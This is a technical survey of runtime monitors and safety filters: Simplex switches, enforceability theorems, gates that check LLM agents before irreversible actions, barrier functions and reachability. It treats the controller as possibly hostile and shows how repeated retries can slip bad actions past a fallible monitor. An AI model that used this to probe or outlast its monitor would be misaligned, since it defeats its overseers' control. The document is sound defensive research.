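# Where runtime monitors can be sound: physical invariants, longer horizons and judgments of meaning

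## What a runtime monitor is and what makes one sound

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system during operation and blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated rule. Engineers use them when they cannot verify the main controller in advance, usually because it is too complex. The controller may be a neural network that flies an aircraft, a planning program that moves a robot arm, a large language model that acts by calling software tools over many steps (an LLM agent), or a human pilot.

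The usual design has three parts. An unverified controller, called a learned controller if it was produced by machine learning, proposes an action at each step. The monitor checks the proposed action and the system's current state against the rule. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, takes over when the monitor intervenes. On the F-16 fighter, for instance, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

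Some monitors, called safety filters, make the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system safe, instead of switching to another controller. In practice the difference is often small. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters compute a safety margin for the current state and action, let the action through if the margin is above a minimum, and override it otherwise.

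The design lets engineers check safety separately from performance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so it gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes. This matters a good deal for learned controllers, which developers often retrain. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor should raise confidence in a system but doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

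### Origins in computer security and control engineering

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though any of them might be hostile and able to write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permissions. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Security engineers now call the second requirement, that every action with an effect passes through the monitor, complete mediation. Commercial systems of the day failed the three requirements. One operating system that Anderson examined suspended its memory checks while its own supervisor program ran on a user's behalf, and the supervisor and its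 supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University were working on a problem in factories, where managers refused better control software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains why running several computers and taking a majority vote did not help. An upgrade to a minority of the computers has no effect, and an upgrade to the majority brings the system down if it contains a bug. The team's Simplex architecture instead uses a verified switch to hand control from the unverified controller to a backup before safety is lost. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members could rewrite the control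 software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked, and the new code could improve the balancing but not degrade it. The demonstration tested only the bugs the audience thought of, so the general claim that faulty code cannot degrade control still needs a proof.

Sorting a list shows how such a proof can work. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha imagines pairing a fast sorting program that nobody can verify with a slow one that has been verified. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in a single pass whether they are in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person replaced it.

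Physical control is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. The monitor can instead make a weaker check, whether the command would leave the system in a state the backup can still handle. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a simpler secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can manage.

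### Soundness and transparency

A monitor is sound if, under the stated assumptions, every run it permits obeys the rule, whatever the controller proposes. It is transparent if it never alters behaviour that already obeys the rule. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) call a monitor an effective enforcer only if it is both. In their notation, the controller attempts a sequence of actions σ and the monitor outputs a sequence τ. For every σ, τ must obey the rule, and if σ already obeys it, τ must be equivalent to σ.

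Either property is easy to achieve alone. A monitor that allows everything is transparent but enforces nothing. One that blocks everything is sound for any rule that an idle system obeys, which excludes rules for keeping an aircraft in the air. Less extreme monitors can also block too much. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes a monitor that suppresses a program's requests on every port except one. This makes a misbehaving program obey the rule, but it also severely restricts a program that was already obeying it.

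The usual definition of transparency protects only systems that obey the rule throughout. After a single violation, the monitor may interfere without limit, so a learned controller that errs once in a long run loses all protection. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) addresses this with eventual transparency, which requires the monitor to stop interfering as soon as the system's remaining behaviour is acceptable.

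A close counterpart in control engineering is the perfect safety filter, which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines as one that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. The paper proves that a controller that learns by trial and reward behind such a filter can match, in the long run, the best performance available to any controller that respects the rule. This result implies that any performance lost to a monitor comes from needless blocking rather than from safety itself. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, and building one requires knowing exactly which actions are safe. Where nobody can prove soundness or transparency, researchers instead measure the miss rate, which is the share of violations a monitor lets through, and the false-block rate, which is the share of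 acceptable actions it stops.

### The allowed set and the safe set

A monitor that waits until the rule is about to break will usually be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The rule is that the car must not hit the wall. It hasn't yet, so the car is in the allowed set, which contains the states that do not break the rule now. But it is outside the safe set, which contains only the allowed states from which some available control keeps the system within the rule forever.

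A car at speed *v* whose brakes decelerate it at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. The allowed set is every state with some distance left to the wall, and the safe set is every state with more than *v*²/2*a* left. At a deceleration of one g, stopping from 100 miles per hour takes about 334 feet. A car two feet from the wall is in the safe set only if its speed is below about 8 miles per hour.

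Suppose the monitor permits an action only if the next state is also in the safe set. Membership of the safe set is then an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true at every later step. A car that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it and never hits the wall. The monitor checks only one step ahead, but the guarantee holds indefinitely because the safe set was computed beforehand by looking much further ahead. A guarantee's horizon is how far ahead we must reason to establish it, in time or in number of actions.

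For most real machines, nobody can compute the safe set exactly. Engineers instead use a smaller set, the states from which they have proved that a particular backup controller keeps the rule. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues call this the recoverable region in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*. If the region is much too small, the monitor is still sound but repeatedly takes control when it doesn't need to. They therefore enlarge the region during operation. When the main controller is heading for a state outside the region, the software tries to prove that the backup could keep the rule from there, and adds the state if the proof succeeds.

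Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* when a guarantee survives a change of controller. At each step, the monitor certifies a set of actions, and the controller must pick from that set or give way to the backup. They proved that the chance of a violation over the whole run is then at most Σα + η, where each α is the chance that one step's certified set contains a bad action and η is the risk left over in the design of the backup. This bound does not depend on the controller, so it holds even if developers retrain the controller or replace it mid-run, or if the controller is hostile.

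Checking proposals one at a time against an error rate gives no such protection. Wan and colleagues consider a monitor that wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals. If the controller tries again after each refusal and the errors are independent, the chance that a bad action gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. Correlated errors can make this increase smaller. The increase can occur without malice, since many planners routinely retry.

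### Five assumptions behind every guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind rests on five assumptions: an accurate enough model, correct sensor readings, a backup action that works, complete mediation, and a rule that states what people want. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes assumptions as the bridge between a mathematical result and the deployed system. A theorem is proved about a model, and it applies to the machine only if the assumptions are true of that machine. The paper surveys 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance and finds 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees, most commonly assumptions about the model.

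A monitor can approve unsafe states if its model is wrong. On ice, with a quarter of the braking force, the car needs four times the distance to stop, so a monitor that uses the dry-road figure will approve states from which the car can no longer stop in time. Engineers can guard against this by including a range of possible behaviour in the model, but this makes the safe set smaller.

Sensing can fail through noise, delay or attack. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, distinguishes the time a computer takes to produce an action from the age of the observation behind it. A robot may always have its next action ready and still reach for a mug that has moved, because its observation is out of date. Deliberate tampering is worse because existing guarantees don't cover it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) reports that every version of runtime assurance its authors know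 of treats the monitor's estimation error as either zero or random. Wan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies even without tampering. When two situations produce identical readings but call for opposite decisions, the risk of approving a bad action and the rate of needless refusals add up to at least one. Li and colleagues found that papers often leave their sensing and perception assumptions vague.

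Many papers assume a working backup. Maderbacher and colleagues object that a design which merely assumes a correct backup and a correct switch loses the guarantees it was meant to provide. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that the backup's guarantee cannot simply rest on the assumption whose failure caused the switch. For example, a backup that steers by camera is no help when the camera has failed. A backup also cannot always reverse what has already happened. In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2015) distinguish actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, and repeat an older warning that a sent email cannot be undone.

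Complete mediation is Anderson's requirement that the check run every time. A monitor on a robot's motors guarantees nothing about what the robot sends over a network. For software, *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* asks developers to show that the monitor covers every effect the specification mentions, across tools and storage.

No proof can show that a monitor's rule is the right one. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs. In a water-tank example, Maderbacher and colleagues require that the level never exceed 0.8 metres. An empty tank satisfies that rule, so they also require that if the level in the right-hand tank falls below 0.12 metres, it must reach 0.3 metres within 30 time units.

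A second monitor could check some of these assumptions during operation, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that they hold. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* recommends that such a monitor report each assumption as established, violated or unknown, and count stale or missing evidence as unknown. Periodic checks are not enough for an assumption that can fail at any moment, because it may fail after the last check and just before an irreversible action.

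### A ladder of properties

Rules differ in how much information a monitor needs to apply them. The rules that need the least depend on one readable value. In the water-tank example, the backup closes the inflow once the left-hand gauge passes 0.7 metres, which leaves ten centimetres before the limit.

At the next level up, the monitor needs a physical state and the laws by which it changes. The car is an example, because whether it can stop before the wall depends on both its distance from the wall and its speed, and the stopping formula connects them.

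Other rules depend on the history of actions. Under the Chinese Wall policy, which Ligatti and colleagues list among the rules that program monitors have enforced, a consultant who has opened one client's files may not open those of a competitor. Opening the same file can therefore be allowed at first and forbidden later. To enforce this rule, the monitor needs a complete record of past actions but no knowledge of physics.

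Rules whose outcome depends on how others behave rank higher still. Hobbs and colleagues describe two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. The safe set for the wingman depends on what the lead pilot may do next. The laws of motion limit what the lead pilot can do but don't determine it, so the designer has to make an assumption about how the lead pilot will behave.

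Rules on the top rung concern the meaning of a scene or a text. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system is talking with a person and a safety filter should change the system's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. A condition such as "this advice is dangerous" or "this message reveals private data" is a semantic predicate, which depends on meaning rather than on a quantity that can be read directly. One system may be subject to rules from several rungs at once, as a car is on a street full of pedestrians.

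The evidence needs to show how far up this ladder a monitor can remain sound under assumptions that hold in service, and how much transparency and how long a horizon it must give up to do so. For an LLM agent, which works with files, messages and payments, it is also unclear what, if anything, a monitor could use in the way the car's monitor uses distance and speed.

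## Theorems on which rules any monitor can enforce

There are rules that no monitor can enforce, however good its sensors or fast its computer. In the theorems that prove this, a trace is the sequence of actions or states in one run of a system. A trace can be infinite, because servers and controllers often have no planned end. A rule divides all possible traces into those that obey it and those that break it.

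### Safety and liveness

Suppose a bank must serve customers in the order they arrive. Once it has served a later customer ahead of an earlier one, nothing it does afterwards can make that run, or trace, obey the rule. The finite part of the trace up to that point is called a bad prefix. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition that most later work uses, in which a safety property is a rule for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. Let P be the set of traces that obey the rule, and let σᵢ be the first *i* states of a trace σ. P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some *i* such that σᵢ followed by any continuation β is also outside P.

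P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β such that α followed by β is in P. An example is the rule that every request eventually receives service. Even if a request has waited a year, service tomorrow would satisfy the rule, so nobody can establish a violation by watching for a finite time. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because the violation is final once the deadline passes without service.

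Many rules combine safety and liveness. A program that must finish with the right answer must never finish with a wrong one, which is a safety property, and must eventually finish, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule splits in this way. The safety part of a rule P consists of all traces that contain no bad prefix for P. The liveness part consists of the traces in P and all traces that contain a bad prefix. The traces that belong to both parts are exactly the traces in P. The second part is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in it. If the sequence is a bad prefix, any continuation will do, and if it isn't, it has a continuation in P.

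Safety and liveness properties also need different kinds of proof. Safety proofs use an invariant, such as that a car always stays in its safe set. Liveness proofs typically use a quantity that shrinks during the run and cannot shrink forever.

### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that observe a program's steps one at a time and terminate the program when the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. The paper proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

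The proof depends on how little information the monitor has. It observes a single run, so whether the rule allows that run cannot depend on other runs. It has no information about the future, so it must reject an unacceptable beginning even if later steps could correct it, because the program might halt before they happen. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. Every forbidden run therefore has a finite beginning that the monitor rejects together with all its continuations, which makes the rule a safety property.

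Schneider's main example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, one that permits everything and one that permits everything except sending, and it moves from the first to the second when a file is read. Another example is a seller who has taken payment for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the customer has received the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it. The seller may stop working, and after any finite period of inactivity the service could still come later.

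Removing runs never breaks a safety property, so engineers can place several monitors in series to enforce all their rules together. For the same reason, they can enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one that is easier to check, though this may reduce transparency. Schneider also found that letting the program try a different step after a refusal, instead of terminating it, does not increase the set of rules a monitor can enforce.

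### Events a monitor can observe but not prevent

The converse of the theorem is false, because some safety properties are unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because the violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is terminated. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

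*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, turns this observation into a general condition. It divides events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones the monitor can only observe, such as a clock tick. A rule is enforceable only if every violation becomes final at a controllable event.

A rule that forbids any login for three time units after a failed attempt is enforceable. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can block logins until enough ticks have passed. A rule that requires a delivery within three time units of each request is not enforceable. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the run still obeys the rule, so the monitor has no reason to intervene. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

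A car's monitor has the same limit. If it could only withhold commands, the car would coast into the wall, so engineers also give it control of the brakes. Whether a monitor can enforce a safety property on a physical machine therefore depends on both how the property is worded and which events the monitor can cause or prevent.

### Rules that compare several runs

An observer who has only one run of a program cannot tell whether the program obeys certain important rules, such as the rule that no secret may influence its output. If the program prints 0, it may always print 0, or it may print 0 because the secret is an even number. To find out, we have to compare the run with another that has the same public inputs and a different secret. If the outputs differ, and nothing else could account for the difference, the secret influenced them.

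Computer scientists call such rules hyperproperties. An ordinary rule is a set of permitted traces, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, so whether a program satisfies it depends on all the program's possible runs taken together. Schneider's proof excludes hyperproperties at its first step, because a monitor observes only one run.

Blocking can even violate a hyperproperty, though it can't violate a safety property. Schneider points out that variables are uncorrelated across the set of all conceivable runs but may be correlated in a smaller set. For example, if a monitor blocks a message only when a secret number is odd, anyone who notices that the message is missing learns something about the secret.

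Monitors meant to prevent leaks avoid the problem by enforcing a stricter safety property that implies the absence of leaks. The rule against sending after reading a file can serve this purpose if files are the only source of secrets and messages are the only way out. It also blocks every harmless message that follows a file read. Improving how the monitor judges single runs could not entirely remove this loss of transparency.

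### Monitors that hold actions back

Besides stopping a program, a monitor can drop individual actions or insert new ones. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors with these abilities and uses the name edit automaton for one that can both drop and insert actions. How far these abilities extend the set of enforceable rules depends on how strictly transparency is defined.

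Under the strict definition, the monitor must release each action of an acceptable run before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can then enforce only safety properties if the program may attempt any sequence of actions. If the monitor alters an unacceptable beginning, it also alters every acceptable run that starts the same way, which the definition forbids. Advance knowledge of the program can relax this limit. For example, if engineers have rewritten a program so that it always closes its files before exiting, a monitor can safely let it open one. No such knowledge is available for an unverified controller.

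Edit automata are far more powerful under the usual, looser definition, which requires only an equivalent output. They can enforce any rule on runs that end. The automaton holds back every action until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases the held actions. If that point never comes, those actions never take effect.

In one of the paper's examples, customers at a market may take apples and pay for them in either order, but must do both. If a customer takes apples first and the monitor permits it, the customer may leave without paying. If the monitor stops the customer or permanently discards the action, it may prevent a valid purchase. An edit automaton withholds the action of taking apples until the customer pays, then releases both actions together as a single transaction. If the customer does something else, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

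Rules are harder to enforce on runs that never end. No finite run obeys the rule that a program must never terminate, so an automaton waiting for an acceptable point would hold the program's actions forever. In later work on non-safety policies, Ligatti and colleagues showed how to build an edit automaton for any reasonable "infinite renewal property". Under such a rule, an endless run is acceptable if and only if the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points, so the automaton can keep releasing the actions it holds during an acceptable run. These rules include every safety property, some liveness properties and some rules that are neither.

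All of this extra power comes from delay, which is often unacceptable. Ligatti and colleagues note that the strict definition is usually the right one for interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they can continue. LLM agents typically work this way, reading a web page or querying a database and then choosing their next action based on the result.

### Gates before irreversible actions

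*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that send emails, move money and edit files. Many of these actions are irreversible, so the monitor must decide before each one. Ray calls such a monitor a gate. It receives the history of actions that have taken effect, the proposed action, and answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about them. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. To count as transparent, a gate must allow every action in an acceptable run without changing or delaying it.

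Ray proved that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which finite histories the rule still permits. The theorem excludes rules that no run can obey. In Ray's model, the gate recognises these histories using a finite set of internal states, a few storage slots for data such as names, and counters.

If the rule meets both conditions, a gate can enforce it by tracking the history and blocking any action that would complete a bad prefix. No other rule is enforceable. If a rule is not a safety property, some forbidden run has no bad prefix, so each of its finite beginnings also begins a permitted run. When an agent proposes the actions of that forbidden run one by one, the gate has the same information at every step as it would in a permitted run. To be transparent, it must allow each action, and so it allows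 the whole forbidden run. Ray shows that a gate that makes some of its decisions at random does no better.

The rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation shows the difference between a gate and an edit automaton. The rule is a liveness property because a confirmation can always still arrive. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must decide immediately whether to allow it, without knowing whether a confirmation will follow.

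| What the agent proposes | Edit automaton | Gate that allows the payment | Gate that blocks the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment, then a confirmation | Holds the payment, then releases both | Both take effect, as they should | Alters an acceptable run |
| A payment, then nothing more | Never releases the payment | The payment stands unconfirmed, which breaks the rule | Nothing takes effect, so the rule holds |

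The edit automaton handles both runs correctly, but each version of the gate fails on one of them. Letting the gate substitute another action for the payment does not help, because an equivalent payment raises the same problem and a different action alters an acceptable run.

The edit automaton works only if it can hold a payment without consequences. If the bank confirms a payment only after the money has moved, the automaton waits for a receipt that cannot arrive. A designer who needs a guarantee from a gate has to change the rule. For instance, a gate can forbid a second payment until the first has been confirmed, because that is a safety property. This rule is weaker than the original in that one payment, at most, can remain unconfirmed, but it is stricter about when payments may occur. Requiring confirmation within a day does not help because, as Basin and colleagues pointed out, the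 gate cannot stop time from passing.

Ray's proof also assumes that blocking is always safe. In the model, a blocked software call has no outside effect, so it cannot complete a bad prefix. The gate therefore doesn't need the stopping-distance calculation that a car's monitor needs. But the assumption can fail even in software. If an agent must renew a security certificate before it expires, blocking every action will eventually break that rule.

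### Checking a set of rules in advance

A company that writes rules for its agents will want to check them before use. One basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything, since one that can't is probably a mistake. Ray examined when software can perform this check for every rule that a policy language can express.

For some rule languages, no software can determine in every case whether a rule can be broken. Ray considers a language whose rules may use two counters that can go up or down and be tested for zero, which is enough to imitate any computer program. Ray constructs a rule whose monitor carries out one instruction of such a program each time the agent acts, and enters a forbidden state if the program halts. The rule can be broken only if the program halts. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts, so the check is undecidable for this language, although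 software may still settle many individual cases. The gate can still enforce these rules, because it only has to work out the next step.

Many of the limits that companies set on agents fit a simpler language. Ray's examples are a cap on the total an agent may transfer to each recipient in a day, and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. The counters in this language only go up, and rules may compare them only with fixed numbers. Ray proved that the check is then in PSPACE, which means it can be done with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, though the time required can still grow exponentially.

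Two simplifications make this possible. First, the exact value of a total no longer matters once it passes the cap, so for a cap of $100 the software needs to consider only the whole-dollar totals from 0 to 100 and a single value for everything above. Second, each recipient has a separate total, so if the rule can't be broken for one recipient considered alone, it can't be broken for any of them. A daily cap can use a new counter each day instead of resetting an old one, but it needs a trusted clock to label each transfer with the right day.

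Small additions can take a rule outside this language. For example, a rule that total refunds may not exceed total sales compares two counters with each other. Ray notes that allowing such comparisons can restore the power of counters that go down, and the check may then become undecidable again.

Basin and colleagues studied the related problem of deciding whether a monitor can enforce a given rule when some events are beyond its control. They found that the problem is undecidable for rules written as context-free grammars, which can describe nesting of any depth. For rules that a finite-state machine can recognise, it is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. When such a rule is enforceable, their method also constructs the monitor.

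### The assumption of correct answers

All these theorems assume that the monitor classifies each event correctly. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file uses a condition called "Send", which the proof assumes is true whenever the program sends a message. A real program may have many ways to send one, some of them obscure. If the developers leave one out of the definition of "Send", the monitor will enforce the formal rule perfectly but still let the program send messages that way after reading a file.

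The assumption is much harder to meet when a condition depends on meaning. The third rule for Ray's imaginary email assistant is never to send personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. This too is a safety property, since sending is irreversible. By Ray's theorem, a gate can enforce it soundly and transparently, as it can the spending cap, provided that something always determines correctly whether a message contains personal data. The gate can check the cap by reading the amount of a proposed transfer and adding it to a total, but Ray assumes that only a fallible judge is available for personal data, and analyses that case through error rates instead of this theorem.

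The impossibility results hold regardless of the quality of the answers, because a gate that cannot guarantee eventual confirmation with perfect information cannot guarantee it with worse information. The positive results hold only where the answers are correct, and the theorems do not show how to get correct answers about what a message means.

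## Proofs that a simple monitor can keep a machine out of a forbidden state

A monitor on a physical machine often needs only a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed, and a formula that relates them. Control engineers use these to prove that the monitor will always intervene early enough for a backup to keep the machine out of the forbidden state.

### Why checking one step ahead is enough

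The proof needs a set of states *S* with two properties. First, every state in *S* obeys the rule now, so *S* lies inside the allowed set. Second, the backup keeps the system in *S*. If *F* is the model that gives the next state, then *F*(*x*, backup action) is in *S* for every *x* in *S*. Engineers call such a set forward invariant under the backup.

At each step, the monitor uses *F* to compute where the proposed action would lead. If the resulting state is in *S*, the monitor permits the action. Otherwise, the backup acts.

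Suppose the system starts in *S*. We prove by induction that it stays there, by showing that if it is in *S* at step *i*, it is also in *S* at step *i* + 1. If the monitor permits the proposed action, the next state is in *S* because the monitor has checked that. If the backup acts, the next state is in *S* because *S* is forward invariant under the backup. The system is therefore in *S* at every step and never breaks the rule.

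The argument holds for any learned controller and any set with these two properties, not only the largest such set. The allowed set usually lacks the second property, as in the example of the speeding car two feet from the wall.

### The gap a car needs

Consider a car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second (m/s), or 72 kilometres per hour. It can accelerate at up to *a* = 3 m/s² and brake at *b* = 6 m/s², and the monitor checks it every *T* = 0.1 seconds. We measure the gap to a line just in front of the wall, so a car that stops exactly on the line is safe.

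At speed *v* the car needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop, which is 33.3 metres at 20 m/s. Let *S* be the set of states where the gap is at least *v*²/2*b*. Full braking keeps the car in *S* because each metre it travels while braking shortens its stopping distance by a metre.

The monitor must allow for what the car could do before the next check. At worst, the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can for the whole 0.1 seconds. The car then covers *vT* + *aT*²/2 = 2.015 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs another 34.3 metres to stop. The learned controller may therefore keep control only if

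gap ≥ *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b* ≈ 36.4 metres.

If the gap passes this test, the car will still be in *S* at the next check, whatever the learned controller does. If the gap fails, the monitor applies the brakes, which keeps the car in *S*.

If the monitor checks only once a second, the same formula gives 65.6 metres. The monitor is still sound, but it takes control much earlier. The excess over the plain stopping distance is (1 + *a*/*b*)(*vT* + *aT*²/2), which grows from 3 metres to about 32.

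The test assumes the worst possible command, whatever the learned controller proposes. A monitor that takes the proposed command into account can wait longer before intervening. If the controller proposes to hold its speed for the next 0.1 seconds, a gap of 35.3 metres is enough.

### The Simplex switch

The simplest way to use this test is with the Simplex architecture's switch, which sends the learned controller's command if the test succeeds and the backup's command if it fails. Suppose a faulty controller accelerates at full power from a gap of 40 metres. At the first check, the car needs 36.4 metres, so the test succeeds. At the second, the car is travelling at 20.3 m/s with 38.0 metres left and needs 37.4, so the test succeeds again. At the third, it is travelling at 20.6 m/s with 35.9 metres left and needs 38.5, so the test fails. The monitor applies the brakes, and if it holds them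 on, the car stops about 60 centimetres short of the line.

The switch takes little computation, but engineers must supply a backup controller and a proof that the backup keeps the system in *S*. The switch is also abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish an unlatched switch, which returns control as soon as the test succeeds, from a latched one, which waits for a separate release condition. In the example, an unlatched switch would return control when the car had slowed to 3.2 m/s with 1.4 metres left. The faulty controller would accelerate, and the brakes would come on again 0.1 seconds later. This rapid alternation, called chatter, can wear out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched switch avoids it by waiting until the car has stopped or a person has reset the system, for example. Both kinds are sound, because running the backup for longer never takes the car out of *S*.

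Monitors for different rules are harder to combine on a physical machine than when they only stop a program, because their backup manoeuvres may be incompatible. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If separate monitors deal with the most urgent danger first, the aircraft may avoid the ground but cross the boundary. A single monitor designed for both rules could pick a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this greatly increases cost and development time.

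### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It is a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive exactly on *S*. At every state in *S*, some available control *u* must satisfy

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside *S*, where *h* is large, the inequality lets *h* fall quickly. Near the edge it must fall more slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all, so the system never leaves *S*.

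The safety filter then solves a small optimisation problem many times a second. Among the controls that satisfy the inequality, it picks the one closest to the proposal:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where *u*ₚ is the learned controller's proposal. If the proposal satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For the car, we can use *h* = gap − *v*²/2*b*, the distance that would remain after a full stop. If *u* is the acceleration, then *ḣ* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*). With α(*h*) = γ*h*, the inequality becomes *u* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1). With γ = 2 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter starts to limit acceleration at a gap of 48.3 metres. At 43.3 metres it forbids any acceleration, at 38.3 metres it requires half braking, and at 33.3 metres it requires full braking. The Simplex switch does not intervene until about 36 metres and then applies full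 braking. Raising γ makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

These numbers are for a filter that acts continuously. One that updates every 0.1 seconds needs either an extra margin or a discrete-time version of the condition, which sets a minimum for *h* at the next step. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that the discrete version usually leads to a harder optimisation problem. The continuous version is fast to solve if the control enters the equations of motion linearly, as acceleration does here.

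Finding a valid *h* is difficult. The gap alone won't work, because its rate of change is −*v*, which the controller cannot alter at that instant. High-order barrier functions avoid this problem by also constraining how fast the gap closes, but the standard construction ignores limits on the controls. Wang and colleagues tried one on a simulated car on a race track, for which they could also compute the true safe set. The function's false-safe rate (how often it labels unsafe states as safe) was 25.5%, and the car finished only 68 of 100 trials without a collision. The construction had ignored both the limits on acceleration and the part of the rule that restricted speed. A filter can therefore satisfy its inequality at every step and still be unsound if its function is not a true barrier function.

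### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set instead of relying on an engineer to guess a suitable function. It starts with a function *l* that measures how far a state is from breaking the rule and is negative once the rule is broken. The value function is then

*V*(*x*) = max over controls of (min over all future times of *l*).

*V*(*x*) is the closest the system will come to a violation if it does everything possible to avoid one. Some sequence of controls keeps the rule forever exactly when *V*(*x*) is zero or more, so the states with *V* ≥ 0 form the whole safe set.

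For the car, *l* is the gap and the best control is full braking, so *V* = gap − *v*²/2*b*. At 20 m/s and 40 metres from the line, *V* is 6.7 metres. *V* is the same function as *h* in the barrier example, which was easy to find because the car could only brake or accelerate in a straight line.

A car that can also steer generally has no such formula, so a computer works out *V* on a grid of states. In discrete time, the value function satisfies

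*V*(*x*) = min{ *l*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*F*(*x*, *u*)) }.

The value of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the best value it can reach in one step. The computer starts by setting each state's value to its margin (*V* = *l*), then applies this equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. For Wang and colleagues' race car, they stopped changing at a horizon of five seconds, because by then the car had either avoided the edge of the track or could not. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the practical limit is about six.

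Once the computer has found *V*, the monitor allows a proposal if *V*(*F*(*x*, *u*ₚ)) ≥ 0. The monitor needs no separate backup, because the control that maximises *V* serves as one.

That control usually sits at one of its limits, such as full braking or full steering lock. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes how switching to it suddenly makes the motion jittery. The paper's method instead uses the value function to find all the controls that are safe in the current state, and replaces the proposed control with one of these. This gives smooth motion without a separate search for a barrier function.

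### Shields

A shield applies the same idea to a finite model, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and the states that may follow each action. Engineers treat the model as a game in which the controller chooses an action, then the environment determines which of the possible next states occurs. The controller wins if the system never enters a forbidden state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does.

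A computer finds the winning region by elimination, starting with all the allowed states. In each round it removes any state in which every action could lead to a forbidden or already removed state, and it stops when a round removes nothing. Every state that remains has at least one action whose possible outcomes all remain too. The shield permits only such actions, so the system never leaves the winning region.

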